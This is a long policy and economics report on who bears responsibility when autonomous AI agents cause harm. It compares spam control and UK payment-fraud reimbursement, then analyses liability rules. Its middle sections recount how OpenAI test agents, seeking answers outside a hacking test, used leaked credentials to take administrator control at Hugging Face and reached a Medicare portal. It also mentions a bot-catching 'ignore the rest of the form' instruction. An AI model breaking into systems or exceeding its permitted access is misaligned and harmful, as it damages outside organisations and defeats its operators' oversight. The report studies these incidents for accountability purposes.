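
Not every deployer is so easy to find. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. Neither sender named the person behind it. One, signed "Tenner", said it was an instance of Claude with its own server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to increase that to $10. Its rules barred it from using its operator's identity and from claiming to be human to anyone who sincerely asked.

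Tenner had set up its own mail server without buying a domain or giving anyone a card or phone number. According to its email, identity checks never stopped it in twenty hours. The obstacles were CAPTCHAs, the poor reputation of its server's address, rules against new accounts and the time payments take to clear. Receiving servers, including Google's and Proton Mail's, accepted six of its seven outgoing messages. A smaller host refused the seventh because Tenner's server had no reverse DNS record, which links a server's numerical address back to a name. Google's published rules also require this record, but Google accepted the message without it. It may still have filed the message as spam.

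The other agent had more trouble sending email because most mail providers refused messages from its server, so it used a service on another domain. It wrote to Schneier about sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, 8 had added an instruction meant to catch bots, such as a request that any bot ignore the rest of the form and give the answer to 24 + 24. People skip the instruction, so a careless model that follows it reveals that it is a bot. The agent acknowledged in its email that this works only on naive models.

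When a reader asked whether people might be posing as autonomous agents, Schneier replied "Possibly", though he thought both emails read like AI writing. The senders also supplied the accounts of what blocked them. Even so, the emails show that a message can be presented as an agent's without giving the recipient anyone to hold responsible.

Tenner complained mainly that sites have no way to admit a bot whose deployer wants to label it, and refuse it just as they would refuse a disguised one. Deployers then have a reason to leave the label off. But if email providers favored labeled mail, spammers would add the label too. The history of email suggests attaching the label to a domain or account with a reputation to lose, so that complaints can damage the reputation of a dishonest or careless deployer.

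### Who did most of the defending

Large shared services contributed most to controlling spam. Kumaran says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day and more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These are the company's own figures, but no individual could block spam on a comparable scale. Users contributed by clicking a button, and their clicks had an effect because a provider combined them with millions of others. A provider can also apply a new rule for all its users at once.

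Shared services don't always have the right incentives. Gans points out that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo all benefited from spam, because it gave people a reason to choose a big provider with good filters. These companies wanted to keep spam out of inboxes, but had less reason to eliminate it from the internet. Their rules can also burden legitimate senders who had no say in them.

Agents depend on some shared services that botnets did not. Most need a model, and many deployers rent one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which can suspend an abusive customer. Tenner's email mentions a metered budget for its model, so somebody was paying for an account. To act on a complaint, the company would first have to match the email to that account. A deployer who runs an open model on a private server can't be suspended this way.

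Rao and Reiley preferred putting pressure on a different shared service, the small number of banks that processed payments for goods advertised by spam. They were lukewarm about making senders pay recipients for their attention, partly because no system connected email to payments and partly because spammers could hijack accounts and use them to send paid messages to themselves. Pressure on banks could work against an agent that sells something, but the thank-you email Rob Pike received involved no payment to stop.

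## What does payment fraud show about sharing losses?

When a scam involves a payment, the victim's bank and the bank that holds the fraudster's account usually both handle the money. Since October 2024, the UK has required both banks to help repay the victim, so British payments are a good case for studying what happens when the companies at each end of a transaction share a loss.

In *authorized push payment (APP) fraud*, a criminal tricks someone into sending money to an account the victim doesn't control. The victim may think the money is for a phone, an investment or a new romantic partner. Victims make these payments themselves, so a bank that checks only who is giving the instruction will find nothing wrong. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to trade association figures cited in Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026).

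### The UK rule

From May 2019, banks that joined a voluntary code agreed to repay most customers who fell for such scams. In 2023 members repaid 68% of the money their customers lost. Other firms, apart from one with its own refund guarantee, repaid 17%. The *receiving firm*, which held the account the money went to, generally paid nothing in either case.

The mandatory rule took effect on October 7, 2024. The *sending firm*, the victim's bank or other payment company, must repay up to £85,000 per claim and can collect half the cost from the receiving firm. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or disputes with a genuine seller about the quality of the goods.

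A sending firm can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning that the payment was probably a scam. It can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made the scam materially harder to resist.

Suppose a man posing as a builder persuades a homeowner to transfer a £10,000 deposit for work he does not intend to do. She reports it to her bank, which has two hours to notify the receiving firm. That firm can freeze whatever is still in the account. Her bank then has five business days to repay her. It can pause that deadline to ask for more information, but must close the claim by the 35th business day.

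If the claim succeeds, she gets £10,000 and the receiving firm pays her bank £5,000. Her bank may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it deducts the full £100, she gets £9,900 and each firm bears £4,950.

Before the rule, the cost of the same scam depended on which bank she used. This table leaves out the excess and assumes that a bank in the voluntary code repaid her in full:

| Arrangement | Victim loses | Sending firm pays | Receiving firm pays |
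|---|---|---|---|
| Before, bank outside the code | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Before, bank in the code | £0 | £10,000 | £0 |
| Since October 2024 | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |

The rule therefore halved the cost of this claim for a bank that already repaid its customers. This slightly weakened that bank's reason to stop outgoing scams. Receiving firms had the clearest new reason to act, because their cost rose from nothing to £5,000.

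### What happened to fraud

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers, and interviewed 25 firms and other organizations. It couldn't compare firms under the rule with firms outside it, because the rule took effect across the whole market at about the same time.

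Frontier Economics instead compared scam payments made between April and December 2023 with those made after the rule began. It treated January to September 2024 as a transition, since firms were already preparing. The calculation was a regression, which in words is:

monthly losses = 2023 baseline + transition effect + effect since October 2024 + summer adjustments + unexplained variation

The estimated effect since October 2024 was a fall in losses of £6.1 million a month, or 21%, which comes to £73 million a year. The estimate includes summer adjustments because losses peak every summer, and leaving them out raised the monthly figure to £7.7 million. Starting the transition three months earlier or later changed the original figure to £7.0 million or £5.5 million, respectively.

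These checks all assume that losses would have stayed at their 2023 level without the rule. Frontier Economics thinks they might well have risen, partly because AI tools help fraudsters deceive people. If so, the rule did more good than estimated. But firms might also have spent more on prevention even without the rule.

The number of scams fell by about 34,800 a year, according to the consultancy's presentation, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026). The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of purchase scams for fairly small sums.

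UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that the value of APP scam claims rose by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. This appears to contradict the evaluation, but UK Finance counts a claim when a firm closes it, whereas the evaluation counts a scam when the victim pays. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months or more to report them, so many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. When Frontier Economics grouped its own data by claim date, the trend was broadly consistent with UK Finance's.

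The evaluation is weak on slow scams because its estimate of losses includes only scams that victims reported within six months. If those not reported by then fell by the same proportion, the annual saving would be about £91 million, but nobody can yet check whether they did.

The firms with the highest fraud rates before the rule had the largest reductions afterwards. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule caused the fall, because these firms had the most to gain from better controls. The pattern is suggestive, but firms often improve after an unusually bad period even without a new rule.

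The interviews give more direct evidence. One firm that had been outside the voluntary code expected its annual losses to rise from a small amount to £15–20 million. Its chief executive led a review, and the firm added detection models and a way to hold suspicious payments while staff investigated. Its losses were about half the forecast. The firm told the consultancy that its financial exposure was the main reason for the investment.

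Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Annual losses from international APP scams have risen by £39 million since 2023. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose by roughly £94 million a year, though much of that increase is already in the evaluation's overall figures.

### Victims, carelessness and costs

Firms repaid 54% of all APP losses before the rule and 65% afterwards. Both figures include losses that the rule doesn't cover. For covered claims, the Payment Systems Regulator puts the repayment rate at 97%.

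In the July 2026 update to its own dashboard, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reported a lower figure. Victims had got back £316 million, or 88% of the money lost, in the 18 months to March 31, 2026. The money lost includes amounts above the £85,000 cap and within the £100 excess. People made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified for reimbursement, and firms closed 82% of claims within five business days. Sending firms supply these data, and the regulator has no information from receiving firms to check them against.

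The regulator sees no indication that people have become significantly less cautious, although some critics had predicted that people would take less care if they expected their money back. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness over the 18 months, and about 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

The rejection rate is a poor measure of people's caution, though, because firms differed widely in how often they used the exception for gross negligence. Frontier Economics found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground, while others rejected none. The fall in scams is somewhat better evidence that people didn't become reckless, although improved bank controls could hide a small decline in care.

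The total that firms pay to victims has hardly changed, because they reimburse a larger share of a smaller total loss. But the split between firms changed, with one firm's annual reimbursement costs falling by £14 million and another's rising by £18 million. Any increase was below 0.5% of revenue for most firms, but 2.6% for one.

Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and complying with the rule. Subtracting this from the £73 million saving leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million, which is the range the regulator reports. If the rule had caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, this benefit would disappear. No one has shown that it did, but the benefit is small enough for displacement to matter.

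### Did the equal split make the difference?

Mandatory reimbursement and the equal split began on the same day. The regulator had been publishing data on the largest banking groups' fraud and reimbursement rates since October 2023. Later in October 2024, a new law gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments. All of these could have contributed to the 21% fall in losses, so it doesn't measure the effect of splitting the cost alone.

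The technical report partly separates them. Most interviewees discussed the published data only when prompted, and few described it as a main reason for action. Frontier Economics also checked records of people switching banks and found no clear evidence that low-ranked banks lost more customers. The published data therefore probably contributed little, though a few smaller firms worried about their reputations.

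The best evidence for splitting the cost of reimbursement is what firms did about incoming payments. The UK's split gave receiving firms a new financial reason to look for *mule accounts*, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. They would not have had that reason if reimbursement had been mandatory but paid entirely by the sending firm. Many receiving firms reported more monitoring of incoming payments and stricter checks on new customers.

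A large bank that had belonged to the voluntary code said it had planned its improvements to outgoing checks before the rule. But it said the equal split gave staff "greater ammunition" when they asked for money to monitor incoming payments. The bank added that it might have focused on mule accounts anyway.

These interviews support charging the receiving firm part of the loss. They can't show that half is the right share, because no comparable group of firms paid a quarter or three-quarters. They also don't show how much fraud the new controls on incoming payments prevented.

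### The EU's version

The EU has chosen to divide losses differently. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* summarizes new payment rules that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on in November 2025. A payment firm must cover a customer's losses if it failed to put appropriate fraud prevention in place. It must also refund the full amount when a scammer posed as one of its employees, provided the customer tells the firm and the police. Firms that receive payments must freeze transactions they find suspicious.

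Under these rules, the refund for the homeowner in the earlier example would depend on how the scam worked. If the caller had claimed to be from her bank, the bank would owe her £10,000. If the scammer had posed as a builder, she would have a claim only where the bank's fraud prevention was inadequate. Under the UK rule, she would get her money back in both cases, even if neither bank was at fault.

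The EU rules also make online platforms liable for some fraud losses. If the fake builder had advertised on a platform that knew about the fraudulent advertisement but failed to remove it, the platform would be liable to a bank that had repaid the victim. The UK reimbursement rule gives payment firms no such claim. Frontier Economics heard concerns that the UK rule will work less well in the long run unless other companies involved in scams have similar incentives, and the Payment Systems Regulator wants technology and telecoms companies to do more.

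Platforms become liable only after someone tells them about the fraud, so they don't have to pay for every scam that gets past them. A similar duty would have been appropriate for McColo, a spam host that stayed online despite years of complaints.

The EU rules were not yet law at the start of November 2026. Parliament's economic committee had approved the regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The member states' governments adopted the text in the Council by 27 votes to 0 on October 29 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament still had to give it a second reading before it could be signed and published.

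Firms will then have a long time to prepare. According to *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, the rules take effect 20 days after publication, but most apply only 21 months later. The duty to check the payee's name and the liability linked to it apply after 27 months. Even if the EU published the rules before the end of 2026, most wouldn't apply until about October 2028.

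### Which payment firm resembles an agent's deployer?

The terms "sending firm" and "receiving firm" are confusing when applied to AI agents, because a scam payment moves away from the victim while an agent's email moves toward its recipient. The sending firm works for the victim, so it resembles a service that protects the email's recipient, such as Rob Pike's mail provider. The receiving firm is at the fraudster's end, so it most resembles the deployer, which was Sage in Pike's case.

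Each payment firm can also see roughly what its counterpart in AI oversight can. The sending firm knows its customer's habits and can ask about an unusual payment before sending it. The receiving firm can notice that a new account is collecting money from strangers and immediately passing it on, just as Sage could see its agent's earlier emails.

But a receiving firm has much less control than a deployer. It gives the fraudster an account without knowing what the account is for, and the fraudster usually deceives it too, whereas Sage chose its agents' goal. A receiving firm is more like Google or Anthropic, which supplied the email accounts and the model. If it is fair to charge a bank for losses caused by a fraudster it failed to detect, the case for charging a deployer for losses caused by its own agent is stronger.

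Payment firms split the loss equally because the person who caused it has usually vanished with the money. Many agent cases don't have this problem, because the deployer can be found and could pay for all of the harm. Under an equal split, Pike's mail provider would have to pay half the cost of a message that Sage's agent sent, which seems hard to justify unless the provider could reasonably have stopped it. How to divide a loss when both ends could have prevented it is a question for the economics of liability.

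The victims' roles also differ. The homeowner made the payment herself, so it makes sense to ask whether she ignored a warning. Pike's only part was having an email address. An exception for carelessness would matter more for a company that, for example, left its database open and then blamed an agent for deleting it.

Sharing losses with the recipient's protector could also make that protector overcautious. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had caused extra delays and checks in some cases, but it saw no clear evidence that people used Faster Payments less. Some interviewees feared that firms would stop serving riskier customers. Similarly, a mail provider that had to pay for every unwanted message from an agent could limit its costs by refusing all mail from agents, including mail that people want.

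### What payments have that many agent harms lack

A loss-sharing rule needs someone who can pay and a regulator who can make them pay. UK payment firms need permission to operate, and the regulator can demand data from them and intervene when they don't comply. Even with these powers, collecting the money is difficult. By June 2025 receiving firms had passed more than £74 million to sending firms, but the Payment Systems Regulator found that only 67% of receiving firms had paid within the five-day limit. Some firms had trouble matching payments to claims because the reference numbers were wrong.

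An individual who runs an agent at home has no license to lose and may not have much money. A regulator could bill Sage, but it would have had more trouble billing the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, or whoever was paying for Tenner, the agent that wrote to Bruce Schneier.

Payments can also be traced, so the homeowner's bank knows which firm received her £10,000 and can contact it within two hours. The UK rule doesn't cover payments that leave the country's payment system, and losses on international payments have grown. Similarly, if a rule for agents applied only to deployers who identify themselves, careless deployers would have a reason to stay anonymous.

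Another advantage is that the two firms can easily agree on the size of the loss. Pike's complaint, by contrast, was about his attention and the insult, neither of which has a price. At the rate used in the spam estimates, thirty seconds of his time was worth about 21 cents. The extra £44 million to £56 million that UK payment firms spend each year is very roughly £150 to £190 per claim, although much of it goes on prevention rather than paperwork. A comparable claims process would not be worth setting up for a loss of 21 cents. Complaints that lower a sender's reputation, as at Gmail, deal with many small harms much more cheaply.

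Even the payments rule covers only the money lost. In a survey for the regulator, 85% of victims reported long-term effects from the scam, such as emotional harm, which reimbursement doesn't undo. An agent that damages someone's reputation can cause the same kind of harm without taking any money.

The parties must also agree on what counts as a wrong. Nearly a third of the claims on the UK dashboard fell outside the rule. A claim can fail, for example, because the customer has an ordinary dispute with a seller, which firms sometimes find hard to distinguish from fraud. Deciding what counts as a wrong would often be harder for agents' actions, because two people can receive the same unsolicited email and only one may mind.

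Some agent harms meet one of these conditions but not another. Pike's email was easy to trace to Sage, but he lost almost nothing that could be measured in money. The misconfigured price-monitoring agent could leave another company with a large server bill and no way to find out who was responsible.

The Stockholm café comes closer to meeting all of them. If the agent Mona cancelled an order that a supplier had already shipped, the supplier would know which company to charge and what the delivery cost. But the supplier has a contract with the café, so it may not need a special rule to get its money back.

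## Who noticed when AI agents broke into other organizations?

The owner of a computer system may never find out that an agent has gotten into it, whereas a supplier whose order Mona cancels finds out at once and knows whom to call. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI had built the agents and set them running, so it was both developer and deployer, and Hugging Face was the recipient. Both companies have published detailed accounts, so we can compare what each noticed and when.

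The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and looked for the answers outside it. They got in by combining login credentials left exposed online with software flaws at both companies.

### The timeline in July

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026):

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert goes off, but staff let the test continue | |
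| July 5 | After another alert, staff take a compromised internal service offline | |
| July 7 | Testing resumes | |
| July 11 | | Agents enter production systems |
| July 13 | | Last recorded action by the agents |
| July 16 | | Announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data | |
| July 19 | A new alert goes off, and staff start to shut the test down | |
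| July 20 | Connects its agents to the intrusion | Confirms details that match |
| July 21 | Announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different starting dates, but their accounts agree fairly well on how long the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13 and puts the agents inside for roughly two and a half days. According to OpenAI's report, an agent first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11, about 58 hours before the last recorded action. The actions on July 9 and 10 were presumably preparation.

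It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. On a Thursday, the company said only that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents' activity stopped on the Monday, so the company probably cut off their access that day, but it didn't say how long they had been inside when it first saw them.

OpenAI's accounts also differ by a day on when it first had contact with Hugging Face. Its report gives July 17, while Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), compiled from OpenAI's talk at the security conference Black Hat, gives July 16. On either date, OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims.

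### What each company could see

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through a combination of security warnings that a language model had separated from everyday noise. The company then had AI agents analyze the record of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had touched. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety guardrails, which are meant to prevent attacks, blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

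The analysis showed that the attacker was an autonomous system of agents, but on July 16 Hugging Face still didn't know which model the agents used. On July 20 it told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the network name of an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone there had recognized it.

OpenAI had much better evidence, including records of its agents' actions and written reasoning. Its staff had also seen several warning signs. In May an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5 staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says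 its incident response leaders didn't realize at the time how significant the agents' communication with each other was.

The July 19 alert, too, was about OpenAI's own systems, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in touch three days earlier but had not connected the two incidents. They did so within a day once they had specific evidence to compare.

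iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had heard about it. OpenAI's dates support them on the delay, since the alert came six days after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

### The Medicare portal

In the other case, neither OpenAI nor the operators of the affected site noticed at the time. Early on June 19, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was trying to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. It had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

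OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test and training records, a review prompted by the Hugging Face intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. No published account suggests that Services Australia had noticed anything by then. The Australian government therefore seems to have learned of its own breach partly because a company overseas had detected the Hugging Face intrusion.

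OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency has a security operations center that works around the clock, but staff checked this inbox only once a day and saw the message at 2:12 p.m. on September 11. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. The Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22.

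Some of this delay is understandable, because an unexpected email about an AI model breaking into a government server could easily be a hoax that somebody has to rule out. A phone call to a senior official would probably have been faster. OpenAI had access at that level, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September. Marles says Altman didn't mention the incident.

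The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed them, but OpenAI's statement of September 28, which Gibson (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to change its passwords. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Early findings are more likely to contain mistakes like this one, so a deployer that gives early notice also has to correct them promptly.

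People still disagree about whether this was a break-in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that its own code sent visitors to a guest service that required no login. The files the model wrote to the server may have been ordinary chart images. OpenAI later said that the model also ran commands and reviewed source code, but neither OpenAI nor the government has released the logs. If Martin's explanation is right, the model's requests would have looked much like any other visitor's, which would explain why Services Australia saw nothing.

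### Recipients who found out later

OpenAI's review found that its agents had accessed the websites of three other Australian bodies. OpenAI notified the Victorian Department of Health on September 10, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24.

OpenAI says the institute's case fell below its threshold for disclosure because the data OpenAI's agents downloaded appeared to be public. But the agents had also tried and failed to get around the institute's access controls. Many organizations would want to hear about a failed attempt, and Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what its threshold is.

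Transluce, an outside nonprofit research lab, had already found signs of this activity. It used public records from a website-scanning service to trace agents that probed the institute and two American sites in May and June. It linked the agents to OpenAI and published its analysis on September 23, the day before OpenAI notified the institute. The timing may be a coincidence, but the public could have learned of the activity even if neither OpenAI nor the targets had reported it.

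The July attack also affected organizations other than Hugging Face. Forlini reports that the agents got into four accounts on four services in total. One agent used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. Agents also used somebody's account on another service to store files from July 9 to July 13. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any of these account holders noticing. When OpenAI disclosed the four accounts on July 28, two weeks after the attack ended, it said it would notify the owners of the services.

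Two cases can't show how often recipients detect an intruding agent, especially since nobody can count the intrusions that neither the origin nor the recipient noticed. Hugging Face is also much better equipped than most organizations, with AI specialists and the computers to run a large model. Even so, it stopped the agents only after they had gained administrator-level access and downloaded four private code repositories.

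### What faster notice would have changed

At 09:41 UTC on July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The first leak from a Hugging Face server came 19 hours later. If OpenAI had been watching, it could have warned Hugging Face in time for the credentials to be disabled. This might only have delayed the attack, because agents had found other exposed credentials in May and could have looked for more. OpenAI could have prevented the attack more reliably by stopping the test.

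Less than 13 hours after the agents began running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's systems, they had administrator-level access to several other parts. A notice that arrived the next day would have been too late to prevent this. UK banks have two hours to notify the firm that received a scam payment, and a similar deadline would be closer to what is needed.

After July 13, faster notice could no longer have protected Hugging Face's data, but the company would have learned whose agents it was dealing with. Faster notice might have helped OpenAI even more, because its tests were still running. On July 19, agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If the two companies had compared their evidence on July 17, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days before the takeover.

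In the Medicare case, the model achieved its goal within about an hour, so no realistic notice would have stopped it. But the weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it. If OpenAI had notified Services Australia when it first recorded the incident, the agency could have closed the weakness about a month earlier. On Martin's reading, the guest access dated from an upgrade in March 2025, so the portal had been open for more than a year before the model accessed it.

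### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has restricted its research systems' access to the internet and now uses AI to monitor the actions and written reasoning of models during training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after it knew what to look for, so the monitoring may work less well against new kinds of behavior.

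The July tests also ran without the automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to users of its coding agent. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and it relied on the isolated test environment to protect everyone else.

Another new rule more directly addresses the failure on June 27, when staff received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

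Hugging Face has made a similar change, so a serious warning now reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. This matters because the agents did most of their damage over a weekend. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs has told agencies to review their older computer systems.

OpenAI has been less specific about telling outsiders. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary committee in October, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The plan in OpenAI's technical report says the company will settle who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate". The plan sets a 30-minute goal for alerting OpenAI's staff but no deadline for alerting an organization whose systems an agent has broken into.

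## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost?

A deadline for warning outsiders would take OpenAI some staff time, and it could save an organization like Hugging Face much more. Economists who study accidents compare such costs to decide who should take precautions. *The Costs of Accidents* (Calabresi, 1970) says accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, as far as fairness allows. By that standard, spending an hour to save someone else a minute makes things worse overall.

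The *least-cost avoider* is the party that could prevent a given harm most cheaply. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which the injurer could prevent a loss of 100 for 10 and the victim could prevent it for 20. Only the injurer should act, because the victim's precaution would then cost another 20 and prevent nothing. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) concludes that efficiency favors putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply.

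Some agent cases are this simple. The deployer of the misconfigured price-monitoring agent could cap its request rate in a few minutes, while the company it floods may need hours to recognize the traffic and block it. In other cases the recipient can prevent the harm more easily. An organization that has left private files open to any visitor can restrict access to them once, whereas every deployer would have to keep its agents from opening them.

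### When both sides should take care

Shavell warns that the least-cost avoider is a misleading idea for most accidents, because it assumes that either side could eliminate the risk alone. Usually each side can only reduce it, and both should do something. The quantity to minimize is then

total cost = deployer's care + recipient's care + expected harm

Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Shavell's own example concerns injurers and victims, such as drivers and cyclists. This table uses the same numbers, with the deployer as the injurer, the recipient as the victim and a loss of 100:

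| Who takes care | Deployer's care | Recipient's care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Recipient only | 0 | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Deployer only | 3 | 0 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

For example, the deployer might restrict what its agent can change in a shared database, and the recipient might keep backups. Even when the deployer is careful, the recipient's precaution is worth its cost of 2 because it reduces the expected harm by 4.

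The two sides may not end up in the last row on their own. If the deployer never has to pay for harm, it takes no care. The recipient then spends 2 to protect itself, and the total is 14. If the deployer has to pay for all the harm, even when the recipient was careless, the deployer takes care. The recipient expects full compensation, so it takes none, and the total is 13.

A *negligence rule* makes the deployer pay only if it took less care than it should have. The deployer then takes care to avoid paying, and the recipient takes care because it will bear any loss that still occurs, so the total falls to 11. A rule that makes the deployer pay unless the recipient was careless has the same result. Shavell credits Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) with the first formal proof that such rules lead both sides to take the best level of care.

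The proof assumes that a court can measure care. Shavell points out that courts can establish how fast a driver was going but can hardly establish how often the driver looked in the mirror, so a negligence rule gives drivers little reason to look. Courts have the same problem with approvals of agents' actions. A log shows that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether that person read the request. If courts judge deployers by their logs, deployers have a reason to collect approvals and much less reason to give reviewers enough time. Under *strict liability*, a deployer has to pay for all the harm its agents cause, so it has a reason to do both.

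### Three hundred messages

Suppose an agent is about to send 300 messages to strangers. A reviewer working for the deployer needs two minutes to check each one, and a recipient needs one minute to read it. Reviewing all of them takes 10 hours and saves recipients at most 5 hours, and only if the reviewer rejects every message. If lost time is the only harm, reviewing each message takes more time than it saves.

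A few harmful messages can reverse this result. Suppose three of the 300 contain a false claim that takes somebody four hours to correct, and that the reviewer would also reject 60 messages as unwanted. The totals in hours, ignoring the few minutes that recipients would have spent reading the false claims, are:

| Situation | Review | Reading | Correcting false claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
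| No review | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Reviewer catches every false claim | 10 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Reviewer catches half of them on average | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |

Review is worth its cost here only if the reviewer catches at least three-quarters of the false claims. That is a demanding standard, since Yan's participants caught about 60% of the actions they should have stopped, even though they reviewed every action.

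Reading every message is also a burdensome precaution. The deployer could instead spend ten minutes checking the agent's goal and list of recipients, which would be worthwhile if it prevented more than ten of the 300 messages. Automated review takes even less effort per message. A fair comparison between the two ends should use the least burdensome effective precaution at each, which for a deployer is often a decision about the whole batch.

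### Sending fewer messages

The deployer can also save recipients' time by sending fewer messages. Suppose 100 of the 300 messages are each worth five minutes of the deployer's time, because those recipients may well be interested, and the other 200 are worth only 15 seconds each. Sending costs almost nothing, so the deployer sends them all. If it had to pay for each minute recipients spent reading, it would send only the first 100. It would lose 50 minutes of benefit, but recipients would save 200 minutes, for a net gain of two and a half hours without any review.

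Recipients' reading time is an *externality*, a burden that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how much care people take from how much of an activity they undertake. Under a negligence rule, drivers who take proper care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding how much to drive. Under the same rule, a deployer that checks each message properly could send ten times as many without paying for the extra reading time.

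Strict liability corrects this on the deployer's side, but it can weaken the other side's incentives. If drivers pay for all accidents that careful pedestrians suffer, pedestrians have no reason to walk less on dangerous roads. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can get both levels of activity right, because each side would have to bear the entire loss to make the right choice, and they can't both bear all of it.

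The choice therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Shavell suggests that strict liability suits cases where the injurer does something distinctive and risky while the victim is only going about normal life. Having an email address or a website is part of normal life, and few people would want a rule that encouraged others to give them up. This favors making deployers pay for harm to strangers. The case is weaker when the recipient has invited agents in, for example by opening a service to them.

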